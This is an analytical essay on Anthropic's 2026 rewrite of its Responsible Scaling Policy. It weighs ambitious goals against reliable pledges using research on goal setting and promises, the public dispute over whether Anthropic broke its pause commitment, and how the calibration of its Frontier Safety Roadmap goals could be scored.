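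Anthropic's filing of 10 November 2026 for its stock market listing offers a limited test of this claim. In the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic could make this finding with much milder consequences than under the old policy, which would probably have forced a pause or slowdown, as Karnofsky would have predicted. But its models had also become much more capable, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such a finding. The finding may also have been delayed despite the lower stakes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk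 Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### The grey zone

In 2023, METR and Karnofsky imagined that tests would show when a model became dangerous, and that a company could then use the result to alert governments. Karnofsky now believes there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but can't make a convincing case that it is high.

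Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's experience with biology. By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But passing a test of biological knowledge does not establish that a novice could use the model to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

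He concludes that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm. Competitors would carry on and might find it easier to raise money and recruit, while governments would see no proof of danger. He can imagine cases where a lone pause would be right, but doesn't think he could define them well enough in advance to commit to them.

The same uncertainty is also an argument for precaution, which Anthropic could afford in the case of ASL-3. It becomes an argument against a pledge only when the required protection is extremely expensive, and better tests would not fully settle how much a company should spend to avoid an uncertain catastrophe. Political support also depends partly on what AI companies say about the danger, because that affects whether governments take it seriously. A company therefore can't treat a lack of support as entirely outside its control.

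### What research on goals shows

Psychologists have studied since the 1960s whether hard goals make people perform better. *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (Locke and Latham, 2002) reviews research on more than 100 tasks and 40,000 participants. People with specific, difficult goals consistently did better than people told to do their best. The effects in meta-analyses ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, so the average person with a hard goal did better than roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the comparison group.

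In the best-known field study of goal setting, logging truck drivers who had been loading their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight received a goal of 94%. *The "Practical Significance" of Locke's Theory of Goal Setting* (Latham and Baldes, 1975) reports that they soon reached about 90%. The study had no separate control group, but the change was large and it lasted.

These results support the "ambitious" half of Karnofsky's claim better than the "achievable" half. Locke and Latham found that performance rose with the difficulty of the goal until people reached the limits of their ability or lost commitment to it. Experimenters often set goals that only about one participant in ten could reach, and these still raised performance. This counts against the simple model of the engineering project, in which a deadline with a very low chance of success motivates nobody.

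Commitment explains much of the difference. In *Effect of Goal Acceptance on the Relationship of Goal Difficulty to Performance*, Erez and Zidon (1984) gave technicians and engineers increasingly hard goals on a test of perceptual speed. As the goals got harder, performance rose while participants accepted them and fell once they rejected them. ASL-4 resembles the second case. By Karnofsky's account, staff did not believe in the target, so it stopped guiding their work.

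Unlike loading trucks, safety research involves tasks that nobody knows in advance how to do. *Task Complexity as a Moderator of Goal Effects* (Wood, Mento and Locke, 1987) combined 125 studies and found that goals had an effect of roughly 0.4 on the most complex tasks, which included scientific and engineering work, compared with about 0.75 on the simplest. Locke and Latham also reported that performance goals can interfere when people are still learning a complex task, and that a goal of discovering good methods can work better. A goal to investigate several approaches to security by a certain date may therefore be more useful than a goal to achieve a level of security that nobody knows how to reach.

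Organisations may also respond differently from individuals. *The Paradox of Stretch Goals* (Sitkin, See, Miller and colleagues, 2011) argues that goals that seem impossible with an organisation's current abilities help most when it has recently performed well and has spare resources, because it then has room to experiment and fail. It also argues that struggling organisations are more tempted to set such goals and more likely to suffer from them. The paper is theoretical and gives no effect sizes. It fits the ASL-4 case only partly, because Anthropic was successful and well funded but its staff had little time to spare.

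*Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang, Yetton and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which participants managed a simulated company with either a moderate goal or a stretch goal. Stretch goals helped a few participants, but many others who were given one switched to an easier goal or simply tried to avoid bankruptcy. On average, stretch goals did not improve performance, and they made the results more variable. The participants had less at stake than executives do, but this is probably the closest experimental support for Karnofsky's view that a target can be too ambitious.

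Experimental evidence also suggests that goals can distort reporting. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma found that people who had missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than people who were only trying to do their best. The effect was strongest among those who had narrowly missed. This supports Karnofsky's worry about risk assessments under the old policy, but it also applies to his Roadmap, because Anthropic grades its own progress. In October 2026, for instance, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* counted one security goal as broadly achieved even though the work had not focused on the physical controls in the goal's original description.

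### Whether softer goals are strong enough

Critics of the rewrite doubt that goals without serious consequences will change what a company does. Karnofsky replies that the old policy never made people sacrifice everything else for safety targets either. In his experience, it influenced people mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew that the leadership had publicly declared a goal, and anyone who endangered that goal met resistance. He argues that embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews can still create that pressure. He accepts that it is weaker than a threat to stop training but hopes that more specific and realistic goals will make up the difference. Whether they will is, he says, an open question.

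Research on commitment and feedback makes his reply plausible, since hard goals often improve performance even when failure carries no penalty. But participants in those experiments rarely had a strong competing reason to abandon the goal, as an AI company does. Zvi Mowshowitz described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. Anthropic's promise not to weaken goals merely because it can't achieve them is hard to check, because the company can almost always describe a change as a better use of resources.

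A related fear is that by giving up its pledge first, Anthropic signalled that other companies could lower their standards too. Karnofsky answers that no leading company would have slowed down significantly because of such a policy, so it was better to admit this early than to abandon the pledge at the last moment, when the signal would have been worse. He also didn't want to keep the old requirements on paper until Anthropic needed the escape clause, because staff would then have had two incompatible plans, one based on what was achievable and the other on whatever would make risk very low.

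He also no longer expects companies to compete over the wording of their policies. He hopes that committed employees will do good work under a flexible policy and that other companies will copy the visible results. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this can happen. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei, its chief executive, asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. He says those employers almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This is his own impression, but this kind of pressure doesn't depend on a binding pledge.

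Anthropic slowed down in November 2026 without a pledge that clearly required it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic also planned an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused general releases of new advanced models. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei said he might extend the training delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

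The delay suggests that a company can keep its flexibility and still act. It also weakens the case for dropping every unconditional pledge to delay, because Anthropic evidently found some unilateral delay acceptable while its rivals were close behind. But Karnofsky was mainly concerned about a pause that might last years, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A company in this position could have promised a delay of a few weeks much more confidently than a delay lasting as long as safety required.

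Other companies might copy the format but put little effort into their Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy's text requires these documents to be good. He expects outsiders to compare them with Anthropic's and press for improvement, as long as enough people are worried about AI risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August at least sets a detailed example, with eight numbered claims in its argument about misaligned models alone, followed by a list of ways the analysis could be wrong.

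The policy's checks on quality are weaker. Roughly once a year, an outside party must review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover the quality of the results. Reviewers must assess the substance of a Risk Report only if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and has redactions so significant that the public could not properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic has sought outside reviews before it had to, but a company that adopted the same policy and did only what it required could publish a thin report with few redactions and avoid a review of its substance.

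## Pledging only what the company is nearly certain to deliver

When an AI company publishes a safety pledge, people outside the company rely on it to make decisions. A researcher who fears a catastrophe takes a job there, an investor buys shares, and an official decides that a law can wait. If the company later goes back on the pledge, these people may not be able to undo those decisions. They could have adjusted to a more modest pledge if the company had made one at the start.

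A good overall chance of keeping a pledge isn't enough to protect the people who rely on it. Suppose a company promises to hold a model back until its protections are ready. Four times out of five, waiting is easy and the company has a 99% chance of keeping its word. One time in five, a rival is about to overtake it and the chance drops to 30%. Overall, the company will keep the pledge about 85% of the time, but people have little need for a promise when waiting is easy. In an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued to Anthropic's staff after the February 2026 rewrite that people make commitments so that others can rely on them when circumstances are unfavourable.

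A company that accepts this argument will pledge a pessimistic bound and work out its confidence for the worst conditions the pledge is meant to cover, which in this example means using the 30%.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause unilaterally led to an unusually detailed argument about what a safety pledge is. The disagreement was over what people had been entitled to expect, though nobody disputed that the old policy had always allowed amendments.

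Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. As an example of how they spoke, he cited a 2023 exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the commitment to pause, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about 0%.

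Hubinger answered that he had been defending the clarity of the text, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a separate matter. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages. A week later, the website uses a clause that lets it amend the policy, and shares the messages. The user would feel cheated even though the website had described the text accurately. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because most readers of its policy had not given the company anything, but it fits the people who took jobs there much better.

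Karnofsky denied that the change broke a promise. He had worked on other projects that changed almost beyond recognition, and he expected the same of a completely new way of managing risk. He guessed there was some truth in the claim that people had made career decisions because of the pledge, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent and directed his complaint at other employees. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also denied that the company had made a U-turn.

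Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Anthropic and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thought it plausible that the pledge had also helped to attract investors, but he couldn't confirm it.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers the new policy an improvement, conceded much of this criticism. He wrote that the company's language and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look "much more ironclad" than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation, arguing that the voluntary pledges were supposed to make later rules easier to pass. He would not comment on fundraising.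 He also said that staff could follow early discussion of something like the new approach from January 2025, so outsiders kept relying on the old pledge for about a year after insiders knew it might be dropped.

Thomas's account is credible because he had good reason to defend his employer. Anthropic revised the pledge rather than missing it, because it changed the pledge before it was due and in a way the policy allowed. But it had also let people treat the pledge as a firm promise, and had benefited from that. The people who heard those assurances are right to say that Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense of the word.

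Habryka thinks the damage went beyond trust in Anthropic. He recalled that when people told him America had to beat China to powerful AI, he would reply that China could simply steal the model weights. They would answer that such a theft must be preventable, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. Habryka had long said that it was not preventable, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. If he is right, an over-ambitious pledge misled people about the state of computer security as well as about Anthropic's intentions. The evidence is thin, though, and another commenter who had discussed the same level of security with funders and policy researchers had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy.

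### Right to drop, wrong to make

Several of the harshest critics did not want Anthropic to keep the pledge. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it. He wanted the company to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but thought it would be strange to stop because of a document it had written by mistake. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that Anthropic shouldn't have made promises it would foreseeably be unable to keep. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change in advance, but argued that a good reason for breaking a promise does not excuse anyone from the consequences.

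GovAI held a milder version of this view. Its analysts thought dropping the pledge was better than either pausing and falling behind or keeping the pledge and then invoking the escape clause. They also observed that many people had thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them.

Karnofsky wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in the first place if he had known that people would see any loosening as dishonourable. He would rather people judged each revision on its merits, without presuming it is bad. Mowshowitz replied that public anger was how the pledge was supposed to be enforced. His argument is stronger, because nobody has much reason to rely on a pledge that a company can withdraw without consequences. Since a company can't prevent that anger, both men's arguments imply that the 2023 pledge should have been smaller.

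A company must also count what its staff say informally as part of its pledge. Ruben Bloom, a colleague of Habryka's, said that in 2022 Anthropic employees had told him the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and had used this to justify working there. Anthropic later pushed the frontier, and people then heard that it had never promised not to. Mowshowitz allowed that there may have been no strict promise, but said that Anthropic should have known what people believed and did nothing to correct it. Cautious wording in a policy does not protect a company if its employees describe the policy in bolder terms, so the company needs to be nearly certain of keeping the pledge as a reasonable listener would understand it.

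### Experiments on promises

Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley tested how people react to broken, kept and exceeded promises in *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding* (2014). In one experiment, described in Chicago Booth's *Don't bother doing more than you promised*, sixty students could earn money for each puzzle solved, up to 40, but did not have time to solve them all. Each student had a partner who promised to solve 10. The researchers had secretly told some partners to solve only 5 and others to solve 15.

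Students whose partner solved 5 puzzles were less happy than those whose partner solved 10, and thought the partner had made less effort. Those whose partner solved 15 were no happier than those whose partner solved 10, even though they were paid for each puzzle, and they did not think their partner had worked any harder. Gneezy and Epley found much the same when people imagined a friend's promise to comment on an essay, and when they remembered real promises from their own lives.

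Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* charts one set of happiness ratings on a scale from −5 to 5. The figures are approximate.

| Promise | Happiness at the time | Happiness looking back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken | −3 | −2 |
| Kept | 4 | 3 |
| Exceeded | 3 | 3.5 |

Breaking a promise lowered ratings by about seven points at the time and five in retrospect, while exceeding one changed them by a point or less. A further experiment suggested that exceeding a promise adds little because people give extra credit for keeping one, not because they fail to notice the extra effort. A company that promises cautiously therefore loses little goodwill once it has delivered. If it finishes its safety work in month 12, people will probably be about as pleased whether it promised month 12 or month 23. But if the work takes until month 20, the company will have kept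 its word only if it promised month 23.

The experiments have obvious limits. Big Think's *Why you should be skeptical of a new study* pointed out that the puzzles consisted of counting zeros in tables, and that the students had no continuing relationship with their partners. People who expect to deal with each other again may reward generosity more. The puzzle experiment also had only about 20 students in each group, so it would often have missed any difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations and can't rule out a moderate benefit from exceeding a promise. Different designs gave similar results, which is reassuring, but the results all came from the same two researchers. A large independent replication would be more useful than another small experiment.

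Other research suggests that people do reward extra effort when nobody has promised anything. In *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, about 150 participants gave more praise on average for going beyond a duty (5.53) than for fulfilling one (3.84). They also assigned more blame for neglecting a duty (4.81) than for failing to go beyond one (3.26). Gneezy drew a similar distinction in Time, saying that people are happier when someone exceeds their expectations, but not when someone exceeds a promise. A company that cared only about goodwill might therefore promise very little and then do more than people expected.

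But promises also change what the promiser does. *Promises on the go* reports two field experiments with 406 German students at a university cafeteria. In the first, students received €4, and some promised to pay back at least half. Of these, 63% did so, although breaking the promise would have brought no penalty or harm to their reputation. In a control group that simply chose whether to return money, 22% paid some back. In the second experiment, 54% kept a small promise about stamping a postcard.

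These are large effects for a few words, but 37% of the students in the first experiment still broke their promise over a couple of euros. A company faces far higher costs, and the people who have to keep its promise may not be the ones who made it. Deadlines may be even less reliable. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) repeated a well-known study of whether deadlines reduce procrastination and did not reproduce its results. An AI company shouldn't assume that announcing a date will make the work go faster.

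### Public figures in other fields

Under a policy dating from 2009, NASA generally aims for a 70% chance of meeting both the cost and the launch date of a major project before it commits to them. It calls this chance the joint confidence level. To estimate it, analysts simulate the project many times, allowing for uncertain costs, delays and known risks, and count how often it stays within both limits. NASA usually gives the project's managers a tighter plan than the one it promises to Congress and keeps the difference in reserve.

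In the engineering example from earlier sections, a company that wanted a 70% chance of meeting its date would announce month 16. If it also promised a budget and wanted a 70% chance of keeping both promises, it would need about 84% confidence in each, assuming overruns in time and money were independent, and would announce month 20. Time and money usually run over together, so the right month would lie between 16 and 20.

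NASA's approach is cautious, but it falls well short of near certainty. The agency can accept a 30% chance of missing its targets because Congress knows that space projects run late, and because the law requires NASA to notify Congress when a major project's development cost grows by more than 15% or its schedule slips by six months or more. A spacecraft that misses its launch date also stays safely on the ground, whereas an AI company that misses a date for its protections and releases the model anyway puts other people at risk.

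Companies that run online services commonly leave a different sort of margin by setting their engineers a stricter target than the one they promise customers. A company might promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, with partial refunds if it isn't. That allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If the internal target is 99.95%, the engineers use up their allowance after about 22 minutes and can respond before the company owes refunds. Google recommends such a margin in its 2016 handbook *Site Reliability Engineering*.

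The same handbook describes how a margin can fail. Chubby, an internal Google service, was so much more reliable than its engineers had promised that other teams built systems that could not cope without it. Google responded by deliberately switching Chubby off in any quarter when it had not failed enough on its own. An AI company that promises little but behaves well for years may create the same kind of dependence. It cannot reasonably stage a safety failure to correct people's expectations, so it has to keep reminding them which protections it has promised and which it provides without having promised them.

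Both fields also separate the public promise from the target that staff work towards. A team can aim for month 12 while the company promises month 23, which addresses part of Karnofsky's case for ambitious goals. The team would lose any extra motivation that comes from the risk of public embarrassment if it misses month 12. A company that wants to keep that motivation can publish month 12 as a goal, provided it makes very clear that the goal is not a promise.

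### When a pledge is worth making

How confident a company should be depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose that keeping a pledge gains it B in trust and goodwill, that breaking the pledge costs C, and that the pledge has no effect on what the company does. If the chance of keeping it is p, the expected gain is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

Making a pledge has positive expected value when p, the probability that the company will keep it, is greater than C / (B + C), where B is the benefit of keeping the pledge and C is the harm from breaking it. If the harm is four times the benefit, the company should pledge only when it is more than 80% confident. The threshold rises to 90% when the harm is nine times the benefit, and to 95% when it is 19 times.

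The numbers here only illustrate how the threshold moves. The ratios can't be taken from Gneezy and Epley's results, because their studies compared broken and exceeded promises with kept ones, but estimating B and C requires a comparison with making no promise. The happiness ratings also mix the pleasure of a kept promise with the pleasure of getting the puzzles solved.

The calculation changes if the pledge makes the work more likely to get done. Suppose a piece of safety work is worth 10, and that a public pledge raises the chance of finishing it from 0.3 to 0.6. Without the pledge, the expected value is 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. With it, and with B = 1 and C = 4, the expected value is

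0.6 × (10 + 1) − 0.4 × 4 = 5.0

The company does better by pledging, although its 60% confidence is well below the 80% threshold. If the loss from breaking the pledge is 12, the expected value of pledging falls to 1.8 and the company should not make the pledge.

| Cost of breaking the pledge (C) | Confidence needed if the pledge changes nothing | Value of pledging if it raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.6 | Value of not pledging |
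| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 90% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 92% | 1.8 | 3.0 |

This is the best argument against demanding near certainty, because a pledge with a 40% chance of being broken can still be worth making. But its value depends heavily on whose losses are counted. If the company loses 4 from a broken pledge, and the employees, investors and officials who relied on it lose another 8, the company will calculate a value of 5.0 when the true figure is 1.8. (Those people also benefit when the pledge is kept, which would raise B, but they may lose more from a broken pledge than they gain from a kept one.) A company that considers only its own reputation will therefore tend to promise too much.

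A public goal may also achieve most of what a pledge does. If announcing a goal raised the chance of finishing the work to 0.5, and nobody relied on it enough to be harmed if the company missed it, its value would be 0.5 × 10 = 5.0, the same as the risky pledge when C is 4. The case for the pledge then depends on how much more it motivates people than a goal would, which nobody has measured at an AI company.

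### Whether near-certain pledges only describe what a company would do anyway

If a company promises only what it is sure to do, people may reasonably ask why they should want the promise. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one defender of Anthropic thought that even strict policies made little difference to whether companies paused. In his view, a company that paused would do so because it thought pausing was a good idea, for the same reasons that had led it to write the policy.

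Another commenter objected that commitments are supposed to change the situation itself. He compared them to nuclear deterrence, where each side threatens to retaliate even though retaliating after an attack would do it no good. The threat prevents an attack if the other side believes it. Similarly, if rivals had been sure that Anthropic would stop at a certain point, they might have raced less. He wasn't certain this would have worked, and Karnofsky thinks some rivals would welcome a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. But even if the commenter is right, his argument favours pledging only what is nearly certain, because rivals won't change their plans in response to a promise they expect the company to drop.

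The objection also does not distinguish the company's confidence before it pledges from its confidence afterwards. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of finishing some safety work if it says nothing, and a 97% chance if it promises to finish it. The 97% is what matters to people relying on the pledge. The company is nearly certain to keep its promise, and making it cuts the chance of failure from 20% to 3%. If the work is worth 10, B = 1 and C = 12, pledging is worth about 10.3 and silence is worth 8.

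Companies could probably make many more pledges of this kind. GovAI suggested that Anthropic promise a minimum staff or budget for its Roadmap goals, or require board approval to release models above a certain level of capability. Anthropic could do these things without a scientific breakthrough or help from its rivals, and a promise would make it harder for a later manager to cut the budget or skip the board. But companies don't always deliver what they can, as OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of computing power suggests, so a company should set the minimum at a level it would keep paying for in a bad year.

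Even a pledge that changes nothing inside the company can help people outside it. If Anthropic had promised only its ASL-3 protections in 2023, and called everything beyond them a goal, an official could have seen that no promise covered theft by a hostile state. Habryka's acquaintances might have planned differently too. Karnofsky makes the related argument that regulators could conclude from the rewrite that "we can't leave this up to the companies", which he thinks is true.

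A company that pledges only what it is nearly certain to deliver would promise nothing about the most dangerous situations, because no company can honestly say it is almost sure to stop for several years while its rivals continue. A company could also claim it is being honest about what it can deliver when it is merely unwilling to spend money. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference, but an honestly cautious company should be willing to name the protections it thinks are necessary but can't promise, though it has a commercial reason to do so quietly. One reader complained that Karnofsky's remark about not leaving safety to the companies was a single sentence, two-thirds of the way through a very long post.

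## Publishing the odds alongside the goal

A company that promises only what it is nearly certain to deliver can still publish its other intentions, if it says which statements are promises. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar argument on AI Lab Watch, his site for monitoring AI companies. He thought companies should sometimes explain what they plan to do in various situations and "distinguish this from making binding commitments". He also thought a company that identifies a good action should announce it as well as take it, because announcing it makes the company more likely to follow through and may lead others to do the same.

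A company could also publish odds with its dates. In the engineering example from earlier sections, it could say that it is aiming for month 12, sees an 80% chance of finishing by month 18, and promises to finish by month 27, which it is 95% sure of doing. An official who needs the protections by month 18 would then know that there was a one in five chance of not having them, which she could not have worked out from any single date.

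A company can be 95% sure it will carry out a plan without promising to, and still be free to drop it for a better one. The odds it publishes for a plan should therefore include the chance that it will change its mind. If it is 95% sure it can build a safeguard but only 60% sure it will still want to, it should publish odds of about 57% (0.95 × 0.6, if the two are independent).

Odds are also useful for conditional promises. Some measures are costly and ineffective unless every leading company adopts them. For these, Stein-Perlman suggested that a company promise to act if it gets assurance that the others will too, and explain how it could get that assurance. A company might be 95% sure it would honour such a promise but see only a 10% chance that the condition will ever be met. If it publishes only the promise, readers may expect a protection that the company will probably never put in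 place.

### Anthropic's scorecard

Anthropic has tried a version of this since February 2026 by stating how confident it is in some of the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the targets the company has completed, changed or dropped, and seven had closed by late November. Dates below are in 2026 unless marked.

| Goal | Set | Stated confidence | First target date | Changes | Outcome, as graded by Anthropic |
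| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal report on data retention | 19 February | High | 1 April | None | Finished 29 March |
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 19 February | High | 1 April | None | Reported complete 2 April |
| Moonshot: mock-up of extreme security, phase 1 | 2 April | None | 15 May | Date moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Moonshot: prototype of provable inference | 2 April | None | 30 September | Renamed | Achieved |
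| Policy proposals for governments | 19 February | None | 1 July | None | Declared complete 8 July |
| Automated red-teaming | 19 February | Moderate | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished 6 October |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 19 February | Part high, part moderate | 1 October | Reworded 10 July | Retired 19 October, partly met |

Five more goals were still open in the Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) had last updated on 19 October.

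| Open goal | Set | Target date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies | October 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| Investigations of cyberattacks with little or no human involvement | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Central records of all critical AI development, analysed by AI | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | October 2026 | 15 January 2027 |
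| A strong majority of a list of security improvements, extended in October | February 2026 | 1 July 2027 |

Anthropic never moved the deadline of a goal that had a confidence label. It postponed the security mock-up, which had no label, but most of the labels would not have covered a change of priorities anyway. Anthropic was highly confident that it *would* complete the data-retention report, but for the other labelled goals it gave its confidence that it *could* succeed. A reader who wants to know whether the work will happen also needs to know how likely the company is to choose to do something else.

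The two early goals with high confidence were modest. One was to produce an internal report. After finishing it, Anthropic decided not to set a follow-up goal, saying that it had a major project under way and that other internal processes would keep up the pressure. The other was to choose some projects and begin them. Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had done so, but it is unclear whether it met the 1 April deadline.

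The red-teaming goal was much harder, and Anthropic called it a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict. The company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it wanted an automated method at least as good as all of them combined. It tested the method on eight questions against each of three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The method beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks to months. An outside grader might ask about chemical weapons, which the goal also mentioned. Still, this is a clear success, almost three months early, on a goal in which Anthropic had only moderate confidence.

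The Constitution goal is harder to score. Claude's Constitution is a public document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave, and the goal had three parts with separate labels:

- Anthropic had moderate confidence that it could keep the public document current and regularly check its training data against it. It kept the document current, but stopped the regular checks because they had found nothing that its other reviews were missing.
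- It had high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that did not depend on interpretability. It did publish the assessments, but it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended.
- It had moderate confidence in the parts that did depend on interpretability. By its own account, evidence from these methods now appears in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

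So the interpretability work, which Anthropic had thought riskier, seems to have gone better than the rest of the assessments. If the three parts count separately, Anthropic has closed six labelled items, three high-confidence and three moderate. It met two and partly met one in each group, so the results so far show no difference between the two labels.

Scorers could also disagree about which goals Anthropic met. In July, Anthropic reworded its goal of updating the public Constitution within 90 days, so that the 90 days ran from the deployment of a model trained on the new text rather than from the earlier internal update. Anthropic called this a clarification. It retired the whole goal 18 days after the deadline, when a strict scorer would already have recorded a partial miss. A lenient scorer could count six of the seven closed goals as met, while a strict one who required proof that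 Anthropic had met each goal's original date might count four.

Some of the outcomes are easier to check from outside. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is dated June, so the policy proposals appear to have been on time, although the company declared the goal complete a week after the deadline. Provable inference is a way to show that an answer came from a particular set of model weights, which would expose tampering. Outsiders can judge the work on it from a progress post listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page. They can learn less about the mock-up of extreme security. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. If Anthropic had published odds and updated them, readers could have seen when its view changed.

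The Roadmap also contains a forecast that nobody can score. Anthropic thought AI might automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then. The forecast listed six pieces of work. When Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met, in the November filing that Zinner quoted, it had finished three, was still working on two and had retired one. Whether that is "most" depends on how one counts the retired goal. It is also unclear whether AI had reached that point, because the declaration rested on future models.

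### How many goals a test of calibration needs

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated company may still miss many goals, but people can plan around the odds it publishes.

No one can test Anthropic's labels this way until someone decides what each one means. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

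Suppose that "high" means 90% and "moderate" means 60%. With only three goals of each kind, the moderate ones would do at least as well as the high ones about 34% of the time by luck. Anthropic's identical records are therefore no evidence either way about whether its labels are informative.

A perfect record on so few goals would not show much. A company that says 90% when its true rate is 70% will still meet three goals in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). The chance of an unbroken streak at that rate drops below 5% only after nine goals. By the same standard, showing that the true rate is above 90% takes 29 straight successes (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). Anthropic closed three high-confidence items in the Roadmap's first eight months. At that pace, reaching 29 would take more than six years, and by then the early results would be weak evidence about its current staff or the problems they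 face. If the goals tend to fail together, even more would be needed.

A company could split a two-year project into twenty checkable steps and publish odds on each, which would give it a usable record within the two years. Anthropic says it hopes other developers will publish their own goals that it can learn from. If several companies published odds in the same format, covering fifty goals a year between them, outsiders could soon judge how far to trust such odds in general, though they would still know little about any one company.

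### Numbers and outside graders

A company that worries about false precision doesn't have to publish exact percentages. It can define its words, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Exact numbers allow a sharper test, however. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the company met the goal and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A company that believes it has a 60% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.24. If it says 90% to impress people, it can expect 0.33, and if it says 30% to protect itself, it can also expect 0.33. The company does best by reporting what it believes.

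This works for weather forecasters because they can't affect the weather, but a company influences its own results. If a company gives a difficult goal a 20% chance, it will score 0.04 if it fails and 0.64 if it succeeds. Lower scores are better, so a company that cared only about its score would do better to leave the work unfinished. It could also improve its score by filling its list with easy goals. Anyone who publishes such a score should publish it alongside an account of what the company achieved and how much that mattered.

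The grader also needs rules for goals that change. The simplest are to fix the date and the odds when the company first publishes them, and to count every goal, including retired ones. Suppose a company sets ten goals, meets six, misses two and retires two. Its success rate is 75% if the retired goals are left out and 60% if they are counted. The security mock-up would count as a miss for 15 May and a success for 30 September, and readers should see both results.

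Anthropic already does part of this. It logs changes, keeps the old wording, and must discuss changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports. The log even includes a typo in a deadline. After postponing the security mock-up in May, Anthropic (2026) gave the new deadline as 15 September, and it corrected this to 30 September only at the end of July. But Anthropic still decides what counts as success. It wrote of the provable inference project that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which could mean that it met the goal mostly or completely.

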